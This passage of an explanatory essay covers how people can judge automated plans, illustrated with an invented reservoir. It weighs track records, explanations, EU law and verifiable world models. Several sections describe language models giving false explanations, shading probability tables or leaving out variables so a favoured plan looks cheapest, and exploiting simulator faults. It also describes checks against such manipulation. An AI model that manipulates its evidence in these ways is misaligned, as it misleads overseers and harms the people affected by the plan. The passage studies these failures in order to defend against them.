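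Suppose she wants to use records to decide whether the deep network with rainfall radar, with an expected cost of 14.3 per storm, is better than the Bayesian network, with an expected cost of 14.9. If each plan were used in a separate set of storms, she would need about 28,000 storms per plan to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. Larger differences take far fewer storms to detect. About 90 per plan would be enough to distinguish a partial release from no release after a warning on saturated soil. A simulator can produce thousands of storms and try both plans on each, but the resulting record is only as accurate as the simulator.

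### Outcomes and changing conditions

Outcomes can mislead even when everyone can see them. In the radiotherapy example, following the harmful rule made its predictions look right. To detect the harm, the medical centre would have needed to know how patients with fast-growing tumours did with treatment. A randomised trial can provide that evidence, but an operator can't safely assign releases at random above a town.

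A plan's record can become weaker evidence when conditions change, even if the plan stays the same. Suppose a dosing program causes no serious overdose in 300 patients, of whom 60 have kidney disease. The upper limit on its failure rate is about 1% for all patients but 5% for those with kidney disease, because there are fewer of them. If the program can fail only on patients with kidney disease, and they make up 40% of patients at a second hospital instead of 20%, the upper limit there is about 2%.

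### Plans without a precedent

Suppose a landslide blocks the river above the invented reservoir, and the water behind it may break through at any time. Nobody has a record of releases in this situation, so n = 0. The chance of a clean record is then 1 at every failure rate, so the record can't rule any of them out.

A reliabilist could defend a new plan by citing the planner's record. But a network that has handled a thousand ordinary storms may never have received inputs like those from a landslide, and its success with storms gives little reason to trust its plan for one. A human engineer's record has the same weakness, though she can at least say which parts of her experience she is relying on.

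Some parts of the plan may have records of their own. The operator may have measured how fast water leaves through the gates and how far the river rises below the dam. She can put these measurements into a small model and use an expert's estimate for the chance of a sudden inflow. If the costs and the flood probabilities were the same as before, a full release would be right when that chance was above 0.6. An approver could then ask a geologist whether the chance is that high, and why.

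London's warning applies here too, since an untested theory could be as wrong as the one behind radical mastectomy. The approver has good reason to prefer a plan that can be corrected. For example, the operator could release part of the water and measure the river before releasing more, because she can't put water back.

### Reasons that people can contest

Someone harmed by a plan may have a legitimate complaint even if the plan's long record satisfies an approver. Suppose the invented policy sometimes floods a farmer's field to keep water out of the town. The operator can show him that the policy lowers the total cost, but he may object that she put too low a cost on his field. More successful releases wouldn't answer his objection, because she measured their success with the costs he disputes. He also couldn't tell from a 2% failure rate whether his case was one of the failures.

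London takes seriously the fear that opaque systems will let experts impose arbitrary decisions, and he would restrict each system to tasks on which tests have shown it to be accurate. That would prevent much careless use, but it gives an individual no grounds for disputing a particular decision. A review of the medical debate, *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, finds a compelling case against opaque systems that act autonomously, but not against every medical system that lacks an explanation. For numerical plans, the same distinction would separate an order that takes effect automatically from one that somebody first compares with her own estimate.

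Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, argues that people can often assess a decision without knowing how the network computed it. They need a brief explanation that gives reasons as people usually do, by stating what the decision maker took to be true and what it was trying to achieve. The explanation must also predict the system's other outputs much better than chance. Zerilli bases this on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's observation that the easiest way to predict a chess program is to treat it as a rational player that wants to win. Treating it this way doesn't require thinking that it literally has beliefs.

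One of Zerilli's examples is a network that Ribeiro and colleagues trained to tell wolves from huskies. An explanation showed that it relied on snow in the background. Anyone who knows that snow isn't part of a wolf can reject that reason without examining the network's weights.

Zerilli claims only that such explanations let a person who already knows the field judge a decision, not that they show the decision to be right. He accepts that people need a deeper account when the short one predicts poorly or the system malfunctions. Even a detailed account may not help when a system relies on a correlation that nobody can make sense of. In that case, London would test whether acting on the correlation improves results.

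An explanation can also predict a model's scores well but give the wrong reason for them. In a case resembling the COMPAS dispute, Zerilli imagines a model that uses age and criminal history but not race, and an explanation of it that cites race. He calls the explanation misleading, but still valuable if it predicts the scores. It would be much less valuable to a prisoner who wanted to appeal, because he would object to the use of race, the prison could truthfully deny using it, and nobody would examine the weight the model gave to his criminal history.

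A brief explanation of a numerical plan also tends to leave out the amounts. "The network predicted a severe storm, and its objective is to prevent floods" might explain why the plan called for releasing water, but not why it called for a partial release instead of a full one. To understand that choice, the approver needs the probability of the storm and the costs.

### Whether machines face a higher standard

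Zerilli thinks that a machine doing a person's job should meet the standards people would apply to that person, unless there is a special reason to apply different ones. A council that bans tall buildings gives two or three reasons, and nobody demands scans of its members' brains. London points out that doctors adjust treatments using associations that other people can't inspect, and that a program's accuracy is easier to measure than a doctor's.

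One reply is that people don't trust human experts based on their reasons alone. A surgeon has passed examinations and worked under supervision, and colleagues can also question her about a patient. Holding machines to the same standard would mean asking for both a record and reasons.

Another reply is that a single network may control many reservoirs and repeat the same error at all of them, while human operators are more likely to make different mistakes. But engineers can correct every copy of the network at once, so this reply is mainly an argument for stricter testing before use.

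People can also be held accountable for giving false reasons. Zerilli responds that the networks he discusses, which learn from labelled examples, have no hidden motives, so it is safer to take their apparent goals at face value. That is less reassuring for a policy trained to earn a high score in a simulator, which may have learned to exploit a simulator fault unknown to its designers.

People who demand a complete account of a network's inner workings face a strong charge of applying a double standard, because no person could give such an account of themselves. The charge is weak when they ask only for the grounds of a decision, which people in positions of responsibility often have to give.

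### What the EU Court of Justice requires

European law gives some people a right to an explanation however good the system's record is. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, a mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment rated her credit as too poor. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), she was entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The credit agency told her it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, and the information it sent her suggested that her credit was very good.

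The Court ruled that she could demand a concise, easily understood explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation is meant to let people contest a decision. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough, and the complexity of a system doesn't excuse its user from explaining it. If the agency claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the information to a court or regulator, which then decides how much she may see.

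Even somebody who used a Bayesian network would have to do extra work to meet this standard, because handing over hundreds of table entries would not be concise. The Court suggested that in cases like this one, a national court could accept a simpler explanation, telling the person how far different personal data would have changed the result.

A surrogate doesn't clearly meet the standard, because its rules may differ from those the deep network applied. The company could use one to find a change worth trying, such as a higher income, and then run the network with that change. The answer would be true of the network and would fit the Court's suggestion. It remains undecided whether such answers are enough for other kinds of automated decisions, and how faithful a surrogate must be before a company can present its rules as the principles applied.

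An independent model would not satisfy this right on its own, because it describes reasons that played no part in the decision. If the company used the model to approve or veto the network's output, it would be part of the procedure and belong in the explanation.

The right covers only decisions about people that rest solely on automated processing of their personal data and affect them significantly. The law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* notes that the Court reads this broadly. In its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, the Court counted a credit score as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. It is undecided whether the same reasoning would cover a doctor who usually accepts a program's dose. A decision to release water from a dam based on rainfall and lake levels uses no personal data,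 so the people living below the dam do not have this right.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions that a person makes on the basis of a system's output. It applies to most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation using the system must then explain the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. The article applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

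As written, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main obligations for high-risk systems but did not amend or postpone this article. A law firm's briefing, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gives the same start date for all remaining provisions that the Omnibus had not delayed. Euronews (2025) had reported that the proposed changes would require modifying the GDPR, but this regulation does not amend it.

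It is less clear whether anyone can use the right yet. The rules that classify the systems in Annex III as high-risk don't apply until 2 December 2027, so arguably no system is legally high-risk before then. But Article 86 may need only the list in Annex III, which already exists, and the wording doesn't settle which reading is correct.

A transitional rule adds to the doubt. For high-risk systems already on the market before the classification rules start to apply, the Act binds the organisations that use them only if the design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. If the transitional rule extends to Article 86, a bank with an unchanged credit system from 2026 might not owe its customers an explanation under that article, even in 2028.

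A surrogate would meet at most part of the obligation. It could help describe what influenced the network's output, but not whether an employee reviewed that output or simply accepted it. An independent model could be one of the main elements if the employee relied on it when she decided, but not if somebody built it afterwards to defend the decision. It is undecided whether the "main elements" include the reasons for the network's output.

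Article 86 would help little with the plans discussed here. It excludes safety systems for critical infrastructure, including the water supply. A flood-control system outside that category would probably not be in Annex III. Software that sets a drug dose usually counts as a medical device, which the Act regulates under a different list. An approver who wants reasons for a release or a dose will usually have to require them as a condition of her approval.

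## Language models that write a transparent model for their own plans

An operator who gets only a number from a deep network has to find the reasons for it elsewhere. A language model, which is a deep network that produces text, can write out reasons along with the plan. Suppose the operator of the invented reservoir asks one what to do after a warning, and it recommends a full release. The reasons could take three forms:

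- a rationale, which is a short account in words, such as "a full release protects the town from a severe storm"
- a chain of reasoning, which is the working text that a language model produces before its answer
- a written model, such as a Bayesian network or a short program, with numbers that other people can run

A rationale or a chain of reasoning is faithful if it describes what determined the answer, and an approver usually can't tell whether it does. With a written model, she can repeat the calculation and see whether a full release comes out cheapest, even if the language model reached its answer some other way.

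### Explanations that describe the wrong rule

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested how much a false explanation matters. They trained 720 copies of a small language model to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car. Each copy learned to follow its own hidden decision tree. Every case had ten named inputs, of which the tree used one to four. A third of the copies also learned to give the true rule as their reason, and a third learned to give a false rule that used other inputs. The rest learned no explanations.

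An auditing agent, built from two larger language models, saw ten of a copy's decisions and had to predict others. In some tests it also received the copy's explanations, or the output of a method that examines a network's internal workings. These are the percentages it predicted correctly:

| What the agent received | True explanations | No explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 73.0 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
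| Decisions and the copy's own explanations | 81.8 | 76.4 | 73.1 |
| Decisions and relevance patching | 79.4 | 79.7 | 78.7 |

Relevance patching estimates how much each input affected the decision. This method and a simpler one of the same type added about 3 to 5 points when explanations were missing or false. The other internal methods did not reliably help.

True explanations helped the agent more than any internal method did. False ones lowered its accuracy by about two points, which could be due to chance. The agent could also see ten real decisions that might contradict the false rule, which probably limited the damage, but an approver who reads only the explanation would not have them. Even with those decisions, the agent named inputs from the false rule 21.8% of the time, compared with 15.2% expected by chance.

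The researchers deliberately trained some copies to give false explanations, so Pando doesn't show how often ordinary language models give them. It also tests short rationales, not long chains of reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra, the most capable model the company had broadly deployed, as harder to monitor than its predecessor.

### Getting arrows and tables from a language model

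A written model is useful only if its arrows and tables are sensible. *Bayesian Network Structure Discovery Using Large Language Models* (2025) compares arrows proposed by language models with those in published networks. ReActBN, a method that combines the proposals with data, reproduced a small network about cancer exactly and did best on six of nine datasets. The language models may have seen several of these networks in training, because they are standard test cases, so the result is weaker evidence of how well the method would work for a river nobody has modelled.

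In *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization*, Nafar, Venable and colleagues (2025) kept the arrows of 80 published networks and had language models fill in the probability tables. The better method was to ask for the probability of each value of a variable separately and then rescale the answers to sum to 1. For example, if a model answered 0.6 and 0.2 for a variable's two values, they divided both by 0.8 to get 0.75 and 0.25.

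They scored the answers by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far an estimated set of probabilities q is from the true set p:

divergence = Σ pᵢ × log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

A perfect match scores zero, higher scores are worse, and overconfidence carries a heavy penalty. If the true false-alarm rate in the invented reservoir is 0.2, an estimate of 0.1 scores 0.04, an uninformed estimate of 0.5 scores 0.19, and an overconfident estimate of 0.01 scores 0.43.

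When asked separate questions, most of the language models did better than tables that gave every value the same probability. Two models designed for extended reasoning, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did worse than comparable models without it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best where the published probabilities were near 0 or 1 and worst where they were more even, which is a sign of overconfidence. On a network that predicts industrial dust explosions, the language models did not beat the simple baselines. All of these models are old by late 2026 standards, so current ones may do better.

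The estimates are more useful in combination with records. Nafar and colleagues treat a language model's estimate as if it were a number of extra observations:

pᵢ = (αqᵢ + cᵢ) / (α + total number of records)

Here qᵢ is the language model's probability for a value, cᵢ is the number of records with that value, and α is the number of records the model's estimate counts for. Three records combined with the model's estimates came closer to the published tables than 30 records alone. With 10,000 records, the records alone did best.

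The choice of α can change a plan. Suppose a language model puts the invented reservoir's false-alarm rate at 0.1, while the records show ten false alarms in 50 mild storms. The combined rate is 11/60, or 0.183, with α at 10, and 13/80, or 0.163, with α at 30. After a warning on saturated soil, a full release is cheapest if the rate is below 0.169, which is true with α at 30 but not at 10. The approver should therefore ask who chose α and why.

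Nafar and colleagues compared the language models' answers with published tables, which may be wrong, and couldn't rule out that the models had seen those tables in training. They warn that beating an uninformed guess doesn't qualify a language model for safety-critical work, and recommend treating its probabilities in such work as initial estimates.

### BIRD

Language models are often better at rough judgements than at exact probabilities. Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *BIRD*, use this to build a simple Bayesian network for choosing between two outcomes:

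1. The language model writes sentences about situations that would favour each outcome, then summarises them as factors with possible values.
2. It judges which outcome each value supports, and the program drops factors that make no difference.
3. The program draws 128 combinations of values and asks the language model how likely the outcome is in each, on a seven-step scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely".
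4. It converts the answers to percentages, with "likely" as 80%, and finds a probability pⱼ for each factor value that reproduces them as closely as possible.
5. For a new case, the language model picks out the factor values that the description implies, and the program averages over the unknown ones.

The program combines the separate probabilities with the formula

P(outcome | all factors) = Πpⱼ / (Πpⱼ + Π(1 − pⱼ))

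where Π means multiplying over all the factors. An approver who disagrees with one of the fitted probabilities can replace it and recalculate.

The formula starts from even odds and treats the factors as independent pieces of evidence. In the invented reservoir, suppose a warning and a newspaper's report of that warning each give a 0.58 chance of high inflow. The formula combines them into 0.66, which is above the 0.6 threshold for a full release. But the newspaper adds no information, so the chance should stay at 0.58.

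Feng and colleagues tested BIRD on 350 everyday cases in which people had judged whether one of two facts supported an outcome more strongly or both supported it equally. BIRD's F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.59. GPT-4 scored 0.29 when it reasoned step by step and gave a probability for each fact, while random guessing scored 0.33. GPT-4 scored 0.54 when it was given both facts together and asked only to compare them.

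BIRD did less well at choosing the more likely outcome. With Llama 3.1 as its language model, it was about 1.5 points more accurate than step-by-step reasoning on each of three datasets, but with Llama 2 it was less accurate on two of the three.

*ANCHOR* (Qiu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that BIRD gave no answer in about 12% of cases because it could not match the description to any factor. ANCHOR generates many more factors and groups related ones under hidden variables, so it doesn't have to treat them all as separate evidence. With the same language model, it answered almost every case and scored 0.606, compared with 0.526 for a version of BIRD that had to match at least one factor. Qiu and colleagues warn that a language model may invent structure that isn't real, and that fewer refusals can mean more confident mistakes. The hidden variables' names also need the checks described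 earlier.

Like AUC, these comparisons with human judgement test only how well a method ranks cases, so they don't show that an operator could safely apply a threshold of 0.6 to BIRD's or ANCHOR's probabilities.

Language models can also write probabilistic programs, which are more flexible than networks with fixed tables. *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* (2025) uses a language model to search for a program suited to each question, and ordinary inference software then calculates the answer. *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) trains language models on the probabilities from such programs. This training moves the models' answers closer to the programs' answers, but a language model also wrote the programs' assumptions, so the closer match shows consistency more than accuracy.

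### Why the planner's motives might not matter

Suppose a language model recommends a full release and submits a written model to support it. The approver can have an engineer run the written model on another computer. If a full release isn't the cheapest option in the results, the justification fails immediately. Otherwise, the quality of the plan depends on the arrows, table entries and costs, which she can check against records and with people who know the river.

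She doesn't have to know why the language model preferred a full release, just as a mathematician doesn't have to trust a proof's author to check the proof. The model's training may have rewarded avoiding floods while ignoring lost water, and its chain of reasoning may have been unfaithful, but neither would make a well-supported table entry less accurate.

But a proof starts from premises that mathematicians already accept, whereas the language model chooses the premises of the model it writes. If it can try many versions and submit one in which its plan comes out best, that result is very weak evidence that the plan is good.

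In the invented reservoir, the correct tables favour a partial release after a warning, at an expected cost of 22.9 against 27.1 for a full one. The language model could reverse this by moving ten table entries by one tenth each:

| Probability in the invented example | Correct | Shaded |
|---|---|---|
| Severe storm | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Warning before a severe storm | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Warning before a mild storm | 0.20 | 0.18 |
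| Saturated soil | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| High inflow, severe storm and saturated soil | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| High inflow, severe storm and dry soil | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| High inflow, mild storm and saturated soil | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| High inflow, mild storm and dry soil | 0.05 | 0.055 |
| Flood after high inflow and a partial release | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Flood after high inflow and a full release | 0.05 | 0.045 |

The chance of high inflow after a warning rises from 0.43 to 0.54. The expected cost is now 27.4 for a full release and 27.8 for a partial one. The arithmetic is correct and few of the entries look suspicious, but the district would lose about 4 units on average by following the plan.

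Leaving out a variable can be harder to notice. Suppose the language model is biased toward holding water back and submits a network without the soil variable. When there is no warning, this network gives a 0.142 chance of high inflow, and its recommended action is no release. That probability is correct on average, as with the missing upstream gauge, so it would match the records perfectly. However, when the soil is saturated, a partial release would have a lower expected cost. The loss is only about 1 unit here, but leaving out the rainfall radar in the earlier example could raise the expected cost by 7.5 units in some storms.

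If training rewards a language model whenever people approve its plans, it may learn to write models that get those plans approved, even if it has no intention to deceive.

### Checking a model that its planner wrote

One safeguard is to settle the model before anyone proposes a plan. BIRD similarly generates its factors from the general situation before it uses the facts of a particular case. An approver could also ask other people, or a different language model, to estimate the table entries without seeing the plan. A second copy of the same language model would be a poor choice because it may share the planner's errors.

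Independent estimates can reveal a pattern that no single entry shows. If the planner's errors were honest and unrelated, each would be equally likely to favour either release, and all ten would favour a full release only about one time in a thousand (1/2¹⁰). This test works only if the independent estimates are accurate enough to show the direction of each error, which is difficult when the errors are as small as a tenth.

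The approver can also check the tables against records that the planner has never seen. It would take well over a thousand mild storms to distinguish a false-alarm rate of 0.18 from 0.20, but the combined effect of the shading is much easier to detect. The shaded tables predict high inflow after 54% of warnings and the correct ones after 43%, so about 80 warnings would be enough to tell them apart with reasonable confidence. The approver should therefore test the prediction the plan depends on as well as the individual entries. This wouldn't expose the missing soil variable, or wrong flood probabilities for releases that operators have rarely made.

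Finding a missing variable requires someone to propose a rival model that includes it. The approver could ask an engineer or another language model to build the strongest case for a different release. If the rival model includes the soil and predicts new inflows better, the planner has to explain why its own model left the soil out. But the rival model's author still has to think of the variable, and people may have no word for it, as with Eliciting Latent Knowledge.

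Sensitivity analysis shows when shading could change the decision. With no warning and dry soil, the correct tables give a 0.064 chance of high inflow. Moving every entry by a tenth against the plan would raise this only to 0.087 and lower the threshold for a partial release only to 0.164. Releasing nothing is therefore still cheapest, whatever the planner's motives, provided that no entry is off by more than a tenth and nothing important is missing. Errors of that size could, however, change the decision to make a full release after a warning.

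Automatic checks can remove some bad models earlier. *RefineStat* (2025) keeps only generated programs that pass standard statistical diagnostics. These diagnostics can catch calculation errors, but a program that passes can still rest on a false assumption about the gates.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, apply the idea of checking a plan against an explicit model to AI systems in general. They require three components:

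- a world model, which describes how the system's outputs affect the world and how uncertain those effects are
- a safety specification, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which produces a proof or a limit on the probability of harm that others can check

The guarantee doesn't depend on how the AI system works inside, so the system can be a deep network that nobody understands. For the invented reservoir, the specification might limit the chance of a flood to 10% per storm. The cheapest policy would pass, since it leads to a flood in about 8% of storms. A 5% limit would rule it out and require larger releases, even though they cost more on average.

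Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from level 0, where there is none, to level 5, where the specification holds in every possible world. A trained simulator that nobody can inspect is at level 1, and a probabilistic causal model that experts have fully audited is at level 3. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having language models write world models as probabilistic programs, which could reach level 2, 3 or possibly 4 depending on how thoroughly people audit them. They expect predictive accuracy to be one of the main difficulties.

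An obvious objection is that the world is too complicated to model well enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a plan that provably meets its specification for n steps will meet it in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

For a 14-day plan with ε at 1% a day, that is 87%. The proof doesn't give a value for ε, so somebody has to estimate it from evidence.

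Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system can pose a serious danger only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, in which case sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This shows at most that an accurate model could exist, possibly only inside a deep network where no auditor could read it. They accept that it may be impossible for a model of human behaviour to be both readable and highly accurate. They propose modelling people by a set of possible behaviours and requiring the plan to be safe for all of them. The proofs about aircraft networks treated the intruder's accelerations this way, and failed when the permitted range became too wide.

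*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that no finite verifier can certify every case that complies with a policy once the cases become complex enough, however much computing power is available. Some safe plans will therefore never receive a proof. The approach is still usable, because an approver can refuse a plan without a proof and ask for a simpler one. She may lose some good plans, and when doing nothing is also dangerous, as at a reservoir before a storm, she needs a fallback plan that has a proof.

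In *Towards Safe World Models*, Yu (2026) reviews 163 works and concludes that accurate predictions alone don't make a world model safe. Errors in the observations, the evaluation of outcomes or the execution of an action can also lead to unsafe decisions. For instance, a perfect inflow forecast would not protect the town if the model assumed that a jammed gate would open. The definition of Guaranteed Safe AI addresses this by requiring the world model to cover every future effect relevant to the specification, but that is a demanding requirement.

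### Scientist AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* leaves open who should write the world model. Yoshua Bengio, who co-wrote it, has since proposed Scientist AI, a system that would predict and explain without wanting anything. LawZero, a nonprofit developing the system, bases the design on the idea that an AI can understand the world without preferring that it turn out a certain way.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* describes an earlier version of Bengio's approach. A neural network learns to sample theories in proportion to how probable they are given the data, instead of producing only one. Training can also favour theories that people can inspect, for example by requiring that a theory can be translated into ordinary language and back with little error.

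Such a system would address the problem of shaded tables. In the invented reservoir example, it would supply the chance of high inflow and the effects of each release, while the operator and the approver would set the costs. A predictor that did not favor any release would have no incentive to shift ten entries in the same direction. The system would also report several theories with their probabilities, so the approver could see whether they all implied the same best release.

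"Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor", a formal safety case by a team under Bengio, presents a mathematical framework for a predictor that makes honest predictions without goals of its own. LawZero announced it in July 2026 in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda*. The framework addresses the danger that systems trained to imitate people and to achieve outcomes may acquire goals their designers never intended. The safety case depends on its assumptions, so engineers would still have to show that a particular trained network meets them.

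Scientist AI could still run into the problem of Eliciting Latent Knowledge and report what people would believe instead of what is true. How people use the predictor can also bring back the problem of a model that favours a particular plan. If a second program searches thousands of release schedules for the one with the best predicted result, it will tend to find schedules for which the predictor is too optimistic, even if the predictor has no goals. An approver should therefore have the chosen schedule evaluated again with a model that was not used in the search.
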